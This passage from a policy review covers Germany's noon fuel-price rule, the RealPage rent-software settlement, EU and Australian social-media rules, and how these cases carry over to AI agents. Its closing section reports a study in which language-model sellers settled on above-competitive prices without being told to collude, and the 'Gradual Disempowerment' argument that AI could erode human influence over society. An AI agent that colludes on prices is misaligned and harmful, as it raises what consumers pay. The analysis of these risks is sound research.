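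The Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits in laboratory markets that Haucap and Müller ran in 2012. Obradovits showed in a 2014 model of two sellers that the rule could harm consumers. Haucap also wrote the German study with three others, so the laboratory and German results come partly from the same researcher.

### Germany's noon rule

Fuel prices in Germany rose sharply after the Iran war began on 28 February 2026. From 1 April, stations could raise prices only at noon but could cut them at any time. The government wanted more transparent prices and smaller short-term spikes.

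Jung and colleagues, who work at the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim and the competition institute DICE in Düsseldorf, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the 14 days before and after the change. They used an interrupted time series. In effect, this method extends the trend in margins before 1 April and measures how far the later margins lie above it:

margin = station's usual margin + weekday effect + J (from 1 April only) + trend + change in trend after 1 April + holiday effects

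J is the jump on the day the rule began. They estimated it three times, adding more controls each time.

| Jump in the margin, cents a litre | Petrol (E5) | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling for the station and the trend | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Also controlling for the weekday | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Also controlling for public and school holidays | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Approximate 95% range for the last estimate | 3.2 to 8.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |

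A 6-cent increase in the margin adds about 7 cents at the pump after VAT, or about €3.60 on a 50-litre tank. The diesel estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as the one on petrol. Diesel margins were already swinging by up to 20 cents before the rule began, because the war had caused a shortage.

The daily estimates for petrol peak at about 8 cents in the first week and then level off just below 6. Easter fell in that week, so some of the peak may have come from holiday traffic. Two weeks is too short to show whether the remaining effect would fade.

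The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. The rule reached every station in Germany on the same day, so Jung and colleagues compared margins with their earlier trend, which came from two weeks in the middle of an oil crisis. If wholesale prices fell in early April and stations passed on the fall slowly, measured margins would have risen even without the new rule. Jung and colleagues averaged wholesale prices over three days to allow for some delay, but stations might take longer. A comparison with French or Dutch stations over the same weeks would have helped.

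Denter studied petrol prices in Berlin over the same four weeks and found that the average was higher in every hour of the day after the change, even though crude oil was about a cent cheaper. This makes it less likely that the increase is just a result of using one particular statistical model. But his figures have no comparison group either, and crude oil is a poor guide to wholesale petrol prices in a crisis.

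Petrol margins rose by 6.5 to 7 cents at small chains and independent stations, and by about 0.8 cents less at brands with 400 or more stations. In ZEW's summary of the study, *The 12 O'Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026), Haucap suggests that the large companies held back because they are more likely to attract the attention of competition authorities. The data don't identify which stations use pricing software, so they can't show whether the rule works differently where software sets the price. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for the argument about narrow agents.

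### The price on the sign and the price drivers pay

The study has no data on how much fuel each station sold each hour, which matters because the rule changed when fuel was cheapest. Before April, prices rose and fell throughout the day. Afterwards, they were lowest between about 7 a.m. and noon, then jumped.

A rise in the average posted price can overstate the added cost to drivers, who may buy more of their fuel in the cheaper hours. As a hypothetical example, suppose margins were the same at every hour before the rule, then rose by 2 cents in the 8 cheapest hours and by 8 cents in the other 16. The average margin over the day would rise by 6 cents, but if drivers bought two-thirds of their fuel in the cheap hours, the average margin they paid would rise by only 4 cents. Haucap made a similar point at an event in September, saying that what people pay depends on when and how much they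 buy.

Not everyone can choose when to refuel, and Ramona Pop, the head of Germany's federation of consumer organisations, said in April that late morning is inconvenient for most people with jobs.

### Why one seller might raise its price under the rule

Denter shows that such a rule can raise prices even without collusion, rivals or software. In his model, a single station sells in two periods, and the rule bars it from charging more in the second than in the first. The station sees how strong demand is in each period before setting that period's price. It sells d − p units, where d is the strength of demand and p is the price, and each unit costs it c. Without the rule, its most profitable price is (d + c) ÷ 2.

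Suppose, for illustration, that c = 1 and that demand in each period is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Under Denter's formulas, a free station charges 1.50 when demand is low and 3.50 when it is high.

Under the rule, a station that charges 1.50 when first-period demand is low earns 0.25 in that period but cannot raise its price later. It then earns 2.25 if demand turns out high and 0.25 if it stays low, for an expected total of 1.50. If the station charges 3.50 instead, it sells nothing in the first period. It can then keep that price and earn 6.25 if demand is high, or cut its price and earn 0.25 if demand is low, for an expected total of 3.25. The station therefore starts with the high price whatever the demand.

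| Demand in the two periods | Prices without the rule | Prices with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 1.50, 1.50 | 3.50, 1.50 |
| Low, then high | 1.50, 3.50 | 3.50, 3.50 |
| High, then low | 3.50, 1.50 | 3.50, 1.50 |
| High, then high | 3.50, 3.50 | 3.50, 3.50 |
| Average | 2.50 | 3.00 |

The average posted price rises by 20%. The average price per unit sold rises much less, from about 3.17 to 3.32, because nobody buys at 3.50 when demand is low. Neither average measures the whole loss, because the customers who would have bought at 1.50 now go without.

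The result depends on how much demand varies. If high demand is 3 instead of 6, the station that faces low demand in the first period sets a single price of about 1.67, which is higher than it would like at first and lower than it would like later. The average posted price is 1.75 with or without the rule, but buyers gain overall because they get a lower price when they want the product most. The rule never lowers the average price in Denter's model, even when consumers gain.

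Denter leaves competing stations out of his model to keep it simple. He thinks competition could weaken the effect, because a high early price loses customers to rivals, or strengthen it, because a station also wants to be able to raise its price when a rival does. The model gives a reason to expect higher prices at noon, but it can't predict the size of the increase where stations compete.

### Six months of the noon rule

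By September the rule had few defenders. Claus Ruhe Madsen, the transport minister of Schleswig-Holstein, believed that stations were raising prices sharply at noon to build a buffer for the rest of the day, according to *Kritik an Spritpreisregel*, a report that month by the news agency dpa-AFX. Denter's model predicts roughly this behavior. The motoring club ADAC and the independent stations wanted the government to scrap the rule, although the study had found that margins rose most at small and independent sellers. Haucap said that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such high margins at night.

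The rule did make prices change less often, from about 22 times a day at each station to eight, according to Haucap. *12-Uhr-Regel*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, reports that a first evaluation by the federal government found six or seven changes a day, steadier prices over the day and probably no savings. ADAC instead pointed to a wider gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, which reached 17 cents for diesel in September. Both descriptions can be true, since a price that jumps once and then falls can change only a few times and still have a large range.

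The September report still used the two-week estimate from April for its figure on margins. The economics ministry has to report to parliament a year after the rule began, but the year has been hard to evaluate because several other things affected the fuel market. The government cut fuel taxes in the spring and again from 1 October, low water on the Rhine disrupted supplies in the west, and new fighting in the Middle East pushed up prices in September.

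Stations have broken the rule thousands of times, mostly by minutes. About 88% of the deviations fell between 11:50 and 12:10, according to *Quartalsbericht der Markttransparenzstelle für Kraftstoffe veröffentlicht* (2026), a release by the Bundeskartellamt, the federal competition authority. The number of deviations was 21.8% lower in September than in April.

The federal states are responsible for punishing offenders. dpa-AFX's *Noch keine Verfahren wegen 12-Uhr-Regel im Norden* reports that Schleswig-Holstein had 28,000 suspicious price changes between April and August but had opened no proceedings, because officials first wanted to find out whether anyone was at fault. Hamburg had opened 27 proceedings against four companies that set prices for stations. Fines can reach €100,000.

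Weak enforcement probably doesn't explain why prices failed to fall, because most stations waited for noon or came within ten minutes of it.

In late September, the upper house of parliament, the Bundesrat, was due to consider a motion to abolish the rule, but the rule was still in force in early November.

### A cap on the price itself

On 2 December 2026 the German cabinet approved a temporary cap on fuel prices. The cap limits how high prices can go, whereas the noon rule governs their timing. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Wie der neue Spritpreisdeckel funktionieren soll*, officials will recalculate the cap every working day by adding taxes and a fixed margin to wholesale prices from the past seven days. The margin is 15.3 cents a litre for E5 petrol, 12.2 for E10 and 16.1 for diesel. Motorway stations may charge 35 cents more. According to dpa-AFX's *Regeln beim Spritpreisdeckel werden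 verschärft* (2026), both chambers of parliament still had to approve the plan, and the cap would lapse at the end of March 2027, though the government could extend it until the end of that year.

Among the German fuel rules, the cap comes closest to regulating the outcome at issue. It applies whether a station's price comes from software that learned to punish rivals' price cuts, a matching rule or a manager's guess, and inspectors can enforce it without understanding the software.

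Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, warned that if a cap is set too high, stations could raise their prices to it instead of undercutting each other. On the road with two stations and a margin of 10 cents, a cap that allows 15.3 cents would at best change nothing and at worst give both programs an obvious higher price to settle on.

cash.ch's *Deutschland beschliesst Spritpreisdeckel ab Januar*, a Reuters story on a Swiss financial site, quotes a different doubt from Tomaso Duso, who chairs the Monopolies Commission. He expects the cap mainly to trim the peak after noon, and he thinks stations may respond by cutting prices less during the rest of the day. Imagine a station whose margin starts at 20 cents at noon and slides evenly to 8 by the next morning, an average of 14. With the cap, it could start at 15.3 and slide only to 12.7, and the average would still be 14.

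### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

A marketplace can also make rules for all its sellers. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give sellers more visibility to customers when they cut their prices. They analysed these rules mathematically, then simulated them with Q-learning sellers like those of Calvano and colleagues.

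Suppose two sellers on a marketplace split 10,000 sales a day equally at a margin of 10 cents per sale, so each earns €500. The marketplace now shows customers only the cheapest offer. If seller A cuts its margin to 9 cents, it takes every sale and earns €900 a day. But if seller B's software matches the cut within minutes, A gets the extra sales only for those minutes, and then each seller earns €450 a day. Both therefore have a reason to stay at 10 cents.

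Now suppose the marketplace keeps showing A, the seller that cut its price first, until another seller beats that price by at least 2 cents. If B only matches A at 9 cents, it gets no sales. It has to go down to 7 to win them back. Matching quickly therefore no longer cancels A's reward for cutting its price.

Johnson and colleagues found in theory that rules which reward price cuts can help consumers a great deal, even when sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude. In their simulations, steering buyers could benefit both consumers and the marketplace, but sometimes only with rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. Like the results on limits for single systems, these findings are about simulated sellers. Such rules also require a marketplace operator who wants low prices.

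Austria already has a mild version of such a rule. Its public price service shows only the cheaper half of stations, so a station needs low prices to appear, while Germany's shows every station. If the same limit on price increases worked better in Austria than in Germany, this difference might explain why. Showing only the cheaper half would also be inexpensive for Germany to try, because the price feed already exists.

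### How RealPage pooled landlords' data

American regulators have acted against the supplier of the software instead of restricting when prices can change. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private information about their rents and lease terms, and that RealPage used it to train and run the software that recommended rents to all of them.

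An invented example shows how pooled data can raise rents. A landlord has ten empty apartments and can see that the building next door advertises at $1,530. Without other information, the landlord might offer $1,500 to fill the apartments quickly. The software also has data showing that the building next door signed its last leases at $1,560 and has only two apartments coming free. Because this suggests the neighbour is unlikely to cut its rent, the software can recommend $1,545. The neighbour's software can then draw on data showing that the first landlord isn't discounting, even though the two landlords haven't spoken to each other.

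RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in November 2025. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied with the terms.

| Limit on RealPage's software | What it would stop |
|---|---|
| No use of rivals' private data when it recommends a rent | Reacting to the neighbour's latest leases and vacancies |
| Training only on private data at least 12 months old | Learning from leases that are still active |
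| No modelling of local effects for areas smaller than a state | Learning how hard landlords compete in one neighbourhood |
| Removal or redesign of features that limited rent cuts or aligned rivals' rents | Built-in resistance to lowering the rent |

RealPage would also have to stop running surveys that collect competitors' sensitive information. Two large landlords in the same case, Cortland and Greystar, had already agreed in 2025 to limit their use of competitors' data.

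### One product that reaches a whole market

The settlement has features of both a per-system constraint and market-level regulation. It is a per-system constraint because an inspector can check every limit in it by examining one company's product. But that product recommends rents for competing landlords in cities across the country, so changing it alters many rents at once, whereas a single petrol station could not change many prices by giving up its software.

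If the settlement lowers rents, that will be evidence against the claim that limits on single systems can't contain a market-wide drift. There is some reason to expect lower rents, since Calder-Wang and Kim found coordination only among users of the same product. But this would be a rather special case, because it would depend on having a shared supplier to limit.

There are also reasons for doubt. Users of Lease Rent Options seemed to price as a group, although that product apparently needed less private data. RealPage's software can still use the rents that landlords advertise, much as petrol software uses the prices posted at rival stations. Similar recommendations to neighbouring buildings could also distort its estimates of demand.

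There seems to be no published estimate yet of whether the settlement changed rents. Such an estimate would have to detect a small effect. The $25 a month that Calder-Wang and Kim attributed to coordination is less than 2% of a $1,500 rent, and rents in many cities move by more than that in a year for other reasons. The most useful comparison would be between neighbourhoods where nearly every large building uses RealPage and similar ones where few do. If the limits work, the rent gap between them should narrow after the software changes.

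San Francisco passed the first city ban on rent software in 2024, and Philadelphia followed that year. Because the bans began at different times, economists could also study their effects the way Braghieri and colleagues studied Facebook's arrival at colleges. The comparison would have to account for the fact that cities that ban the software are probably also those where rents worried people most.

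### What courts and legislatures can reach

American competition law generally treats high prices as an offence only when there is an agreement between rivals, and lawyers disagree about when buying the same software counts as one. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over pricing software from Rainmaker. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025, reasoning that each hotel's licence for the software didn't restrain competition between the hotels. The guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the case didn't involve the pooling of confidential data that the government alleged against RealPage.

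A federal judge in New Jersey had dismissed a similar suit over Atlantic City casino hotels in 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Third Circuit, a different appeals court. The facts that matter in these cases are whether the software mixes rivals' private data, whether the hotels have to follow its recommendations, and whether they knew their rivals were buying it too. Harrington's economic test for signs that firms adopted software as part of a common plan deals with the last of these.

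Some states have passed laws rather than wait for the courts. A Californian law in force since January 2026 covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone into accepting its recommendations. A landlord who only follows a recommendation does not automatically break the law.

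New York went further for housing in October 2025, when it enacted a law against software that collects rent data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents to them. RealPage challenged the law in federal court as a restriction on speech, so judges will decide how much of it survives.

Both laws bind everyone in their state, so unlike the RealPage settlement, they regulate the whole market. But they apply only to software that several competitors share. If two neighbouring petrol stations bought different programs, and each program learned by itself to match the other station's price cuts, a prosecutor would find no common algorithm. A regret audit might detect the resulting high prices, and a price cap would limit them, but a ban on shared software would not affect either station.

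## Legal rules on feeds and their effects so far

A European Union law lets officials demand changes to an individual company's feed. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts, American states have passed feed laws and sued social media companies, and China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022. Researchers have measured little of what happened to users afterward, and most of the measurements come from Australia.

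### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Isola, 2026, *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties.

Under Article 34, each of these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates. The Act doesn't define the term, but it names four groups: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to democracy and public security, and harm to public health, children, and users' physical or mental well-being. The platform must consider whether its recommender system makes any of these worse. Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds.

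Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling (using a person's data to predict their interests).

Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), writing for The Next Web, puts that maximum at about $12 billion for Meta.

### One platform at a time

Article 38 is a per-system constraint, since an inspector can open one app and check that the option exists. Articles 34 and 35 are harder to classify. They apply to each platform separately, but the test for its safeguards is their effect on people, and some of the listed risks, such as harm to democracy, concern a whole population.

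If the Commission made TikTok redesign its feed and Europeans then spent ten minutes less a day on it, their total time on social apps would fall by only 1.4 minutes a day, assuming they switched to other such apps as readily as the University of Chicago students did. TikTok's own numbers would show only the ten-minute drop, so the redesign would look more effective than it was.

The Act would work more like market-level regulation if the Commission demanded the same changes from every large platform at about the same time. It has partly done this by asking TikTok and Meta for similar changes five months apart. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, says the latest findings have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. But each case runs on its own timetable, and the first company to change risks losing users to the others.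 VideoWeek (2026) notes that rival platforms and traditional publishers have copied TikTok's endlessly scrolling videos.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for clear, binding rules because many leading platforms share the same harmful design. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may supply such rules. According to Isola, it could require companies to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

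### Cases against TikTok and Meta

Before the Commission can decide that a company broke the law, it must send the company preliminary findings and let it read the file, reply in writing and offer changes. By early December 2026 the Commission had not decided that any platform broke the law in how it ranks its feed. Its first fine under the Act, £104 million for X in December 2025, was for other failings, including misleading blue verification badges.

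All the findings in this table are preliminary.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Alleged problem | Changes the Commission asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, rank less by engagement |
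| 24 July | TikTok | Minors' public accounts | Stop recommending minors' videos to other users |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Rely more on stated preferences, stop using watch time to choose videos |
| 3 December | Instagram and Facebook | Scam advertisements | Verify advertisers, make reporting easier, warn banks early |

In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faulted TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the company's own test, where a 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. According to a Commission spokesman quoted in The Journal, 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. This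 figure doesn't show how much of that use the design causes.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly, and promised to challenge them by every available means.

The July case against Meta was similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) said that Meta's time limits, including those on by default for teenagers, don't meaningfully reduce use, and that its parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. Meta disputes the allegations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

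The November case deals most directly with engagement ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness or body image. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which reproduces much of the Commission's press release, says that the algorithm prioritizes watch time over this choice.

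A teenager might watch 20 weight-loss videos to the end and tap "not interested" on the twenty-first. If the feed's software mostly counts watch time, it has 20 signs of interest and one weak sign against. A feed could give the button much more weight, as X's published formula does.

TikTok said the Commission had distorted how its platform works. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes the company as saying it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

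The scam case is about advertising, but it gives rare evidence on whether annual risk reports reduce risk. The Commission found that the risk of scam ads stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four reports, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

Some cases have ended in promises rather than fines. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025. A year later, Meta agreed to let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the change, according to TechCentral.ie. Neither promise affects how a feed ranks posts.

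### Measuring whether TikTok's safeguards work

Isola's account of TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how a company can comply with the duty to report without measuring the harm. TikTok uses software to space out videos on themes that are fine once but may become harmful with repetition. The company doesn't disclose how much repetition it allows. It rates the risk from repetition and related problems as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

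TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the spacing software handles videos that the rules permit, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether users still get five sad videos in a row. TikTok could measure that directly by comparing sessions with the software on and off. If 8% of sessions contained five or more sad videos with it off and 3% with it on, the software would have cut the share of such sessions by more than half. Finding out whether anyone felt better would still require another study.

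In her earlier article, Isola found that Meta's reports on Instagram and Facebook didn't list mental well-being as a separate risk area, because Meta treats it as part of every other risk. TikTok added a category for online well-being in 2024, the year the Commission began investigating the company. The duty to report may therefore have changed what TikTok writes about, but this doesn't show that it changed what people watch.

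### Who chose the feed without profiling

An unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). This second-hand figure is the clearest on what users did with their new rights. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports that TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, so 0.2% would be about 340,000 people.

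By contrast, about a quarter of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited on X had chosen its chronological feed. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, since the X users had signed up for a study. Also, X's chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, while TikTok's alternative shows generally popular videos, which may be duller.

People given a chronological feed in the Facebook and Instagram experiments used the platforms less, but Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act can't have that effect across Europe while nearly everyone keeps the default feed. Creators also have no reason to make different videos for the 0.2% of their audience who switch.

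There seems to be no published estimate of whether the Act changed the time Europeans spend on any platform. It began to apply across the whole EU at once, so no member state can serve as a comparison. If a platform were redesigned only for Europe, researchers could compare Europeans with users elsewhere. Such a redesign may be realistic, since Tama Leaver, an internet researcher quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), believes that TikTok's American version is already almost a separate product.

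### Whether the law is clear enough

Courts may reject the Commission's demands. Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a company must be able to tell in advance what the law requires of it. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay, infinite scroll or engagement ranking. The Commission can publish guidelines on specific risks, and has done so for the protection of minors but not for addictive design. Morgan agrees that addictive design does harm, but thinks the Commission should write guidelines on it before making demands.

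Morgan also notes that the X decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027, one on Meta's in December 2027 and one on the "For You" feed in April 2028, before any appeals. He therefore sees the findings as an opening offer in a negotiation. A company that fears years of litigation might agree to modest changes, which could reach users sooner than a ruling would.

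The vagueness helps with aggregate drift, because a duty to reduce a risk still applies when a platform swaps one feature for another, as Facebook did in 2018 when it replaced one measure of engagement with another. A list of banned features would not cover the replacement. The duty helps only if someone measures the risk.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law applies to all of those platforms at once, so it is closer to market-level regulation than the European cases are, though it does not regulate how feeds rank posts.

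The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following the results for two years and surveyed more than 4,000 people for its first report, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). 정 and 신, in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, a report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, give its figures for children aged 10 to 15:

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
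|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents of users who didn't know about it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Out of every 100 children, about ten fewer had an account, but only about four fewer used social media. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), a Reuters story, reports statistically significant falls in accounts on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Some children evidently watch without signing in. Their feeds draw on less personal history, so the ban may have weakened personalisation more than it reduced use, though nobody has measured this. Children also now have a reason to hide accounts from surveys, and the rise in parents who are unaware of them suggests that some children hide them at home.

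A separate study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 adolescents and found no significant change in use or in time spent. More than 85% of the under-16s still used at least one banned platform every week. Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, told SBS that only 66% had encountered an age check, usually a box asking them to type their age. Zon.it's *Divieto social agli under 16* reports that 6–11% used private browsing and 2–3% used a VPN, which hides the user's location. The two sets of results are compatible, because a sample of 408 could easily miss a fall of four percentage points.

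Some under-16s have also switched to YouTube Kids and Discord, according to a survey by the market-research firm Pureprofile reported in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). The article doesn't give the number who switched.

Defenders of the ban say it is too early to judge. Louise Holly, a policy researcher at the University of Geneva, says in Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026) that three months was too short to transform young people's habits. The government compares the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), presumably because those laws also work imperfectly. In March the government announced an investigation of five platforms for failing to comply.

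The results provide little evidence about whether it would help for children to leave an app together. A ban could remove the fear of missing out that kept many American students on TikTok if it moved a whole class off the app at once. But four in five Australian children were still on the apps, so a 14-year-old who left would still miss what classmates were posting.

In October 2026 the lower house of Australia's parliament passed a bill that would require platforms to protect children from harmful features, including recommendation algorithms and infinite scroll. Reddit and a civil society group have asked the country's highest court to strike down the age limit, and the court held its first hearing on the merits in early November.

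### American laws, trials and a settlement

According to Internazionale, all 50 US states have introduced measures to limit or regulate minors' access to social media and other platforms, and courts have blocked or struck down many of them. New York has a law on ranking itself, which requires platforms to restrict algorithmically personalised feeds and night-time notifications for users under 18 unless a parent consents. The governor set out the details in July 2026, so the law's effects cannot be measured yet. In California, a federal appeals court let most of a similar law stand in September 2025 while litigation continued.

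Juries have also begun to hear claims about app design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. TikTok had settled before the trial. A jury in such a case decides whether a product harmed one person, so the verdict can't show how feeds affect everyone else. It can still change how much companies expect lawsuits over a design to cost them.

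In August 2026 Meta settled with a majority of the states, which had accused it of building addictive features for children and hiding its research on the harm. TechCentral.ie reports a sum of nearly $16.7 billion, and Internazionale reports up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to change its products, but nobody seems to have published findings on how this has affected use. The settlement doesn't require Meta's competitors to change their feeds, whereas the RealPage settlement covers software that many competing landlords share.

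### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022 and apply to every company that uses such algorithms in the country. Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction, and must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the software uses to describe them. Companies whose services can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022.

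On paper, these rules combine the European right to a different feed with a ban on addictive design, and they cover the whole market from a single date. But the public evidence consists of registrations and new switches in apps, which only show compliance. There seems to be no independent estimate of how many people used the switches or whether they spent less time online. The rules also require companies to promote content the state approves of, so even a measured change in what people watch would be hard to attribute to the ban on addictive design.

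### Free expression and weak evidence of harm

Ranking posts may be a form of speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show as protected expression, but did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is also protected. Feeds ranked by engagement are close to that kind. A company that defends its feed as editorial judgement may have to explain why it takes no responsibility for what the feed promotes.

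A report by the US House Judiciary Committee accuses the European Commission of pressing platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. That accusation hardly applies to turning off autoplay, which treats all videos alike. The "rabbit hole" case is harder because it singles out lawful videos about sadness and body image. If TikTok shows fewer of them, people who post about their own depression may reach fewer viewers who would have found their posts helpful.

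Age limits restrict children more directly. In Computer Weekly, Dittmer, who works on children's rights at Amnesty International, says governments should tackle harmful design while protecting children's right to take part in the digital world.

Sceptics also doubt that feeds are harmful. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson tells Internazionale that public beliefs and research findings differ widely. Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online* points out that distress among young Australians had been falling sharply since 2022, before the ban and while social media use stayed high. This weakens the claim that more screen time means more distress. But something else could have improved young people's lives over the same years, so the fall doesn't show that feeds are harmless.

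Better evidence would separate the effects of the feed from those of the rest of the app. A study of more than 5,000 students in Lombardy, described by Zon.it, found that those who had a social media profile from the first year of middle school were later more than six months behind in Italian and almost a year behind in mathematics, compared with those who joined after 14. Families that allow a profile at 11 may differ in many other ways, and the study compared having a profile with not having one, regardless of how the feed ranked posts. An official said in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* that the Commission's investigators concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. If the case reaches court, TikTok will probably ask how much of that evidence concerns its ranking.

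## How far the two cases carry over to AI agents

Pricing software sets a price and a feed ranks posts, but an AI agent built on a large language model can carry out a whole task, such as negotiating with a supplier, from a few sentences of instruction. A past case is a good precedent for such agents if the harm arises in the same way, the owners face similar incentives, and someone can correct it by similar means.

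A case can match on some of these points and differ on others. For example, if two shops replace their pricing software with agents that also answer price cuts with price cuts, the mechanism and the incentives stay the same. But a rule that hides rivals' current prices from the software might stop working, because an agent that can search the web could look them up.

### From prices and feeds to whole societies

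*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument that draws on markets and online culture. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. This is partly because people steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people's work and thinking. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers, whatever its politicians think of them.

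If AI systems did most of the work, that reason would disappear. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in others, since companies that profit from AI could spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the worst case, people could no longer afford basic necessities. Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system worked properly and did what its owner asked.

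Kulveit and colleagues draw fairly little on the two cases. They mention recommendation and trading algorithms as examples of choices that people have already delegated, and say that such optimisation has made online content more addictive. They expect artists and writers to cater to AI audiences, somewhat as creators already cater to recommendation algorithms. They offer these as illustrations, without measurements of the effects. Krueger, a co-author, also worked on two of the earlier papers about harm from many AI systems.

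The German petrol case matches only part of the argument. Margins rose, but the stations still depended on drivers' money. The case is also weak evidence that companies must adopt pricing algorithms or fall behind, because in small markets a station that adopted one alone gained no margin, although it may have sold more. Social media feeds fit this idea better, since a platform that makes its feed less absorbing may lose its users' time to rivals.

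Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios like this one leave their social mechanisms underspecified. Every feedback loop in them increases the risk, and people are mostly onlookers, although new machines have often provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

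The two cases partly support this criticism. Voters, lawmakers and courts reacted to pricing software and feeds, and their reactions differed between countries. But these reactions did not always contain the harm. Petrol margins rose after Germany's noon rule, and most Australian children under 16 were still using social media after the ban. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI to weaken the influence people have through votes and money, could also reply that drivers and parents still have both.

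The complaint about missing detail is harder to answer. For two petrol stations, one can write down what each earns at each price and see why neither cuts its price. Kulveit and colleagues offer no comparable analysis for a government deciding whether to replace its civil servants with AI.

### Language models as sellers

The closest direct evidence on agents comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set the sellers' prices in a market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning programs. Each of two agents saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or punishment or reveal that the rival was also software.

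Prices quickly settled above the competitive level. These agents ran for only 300 rounds, whereas the Q-learning programs needed 850,000 on average, so the objection about practice time doesn't apply to them. Fish and colleagues also cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI for pricing.

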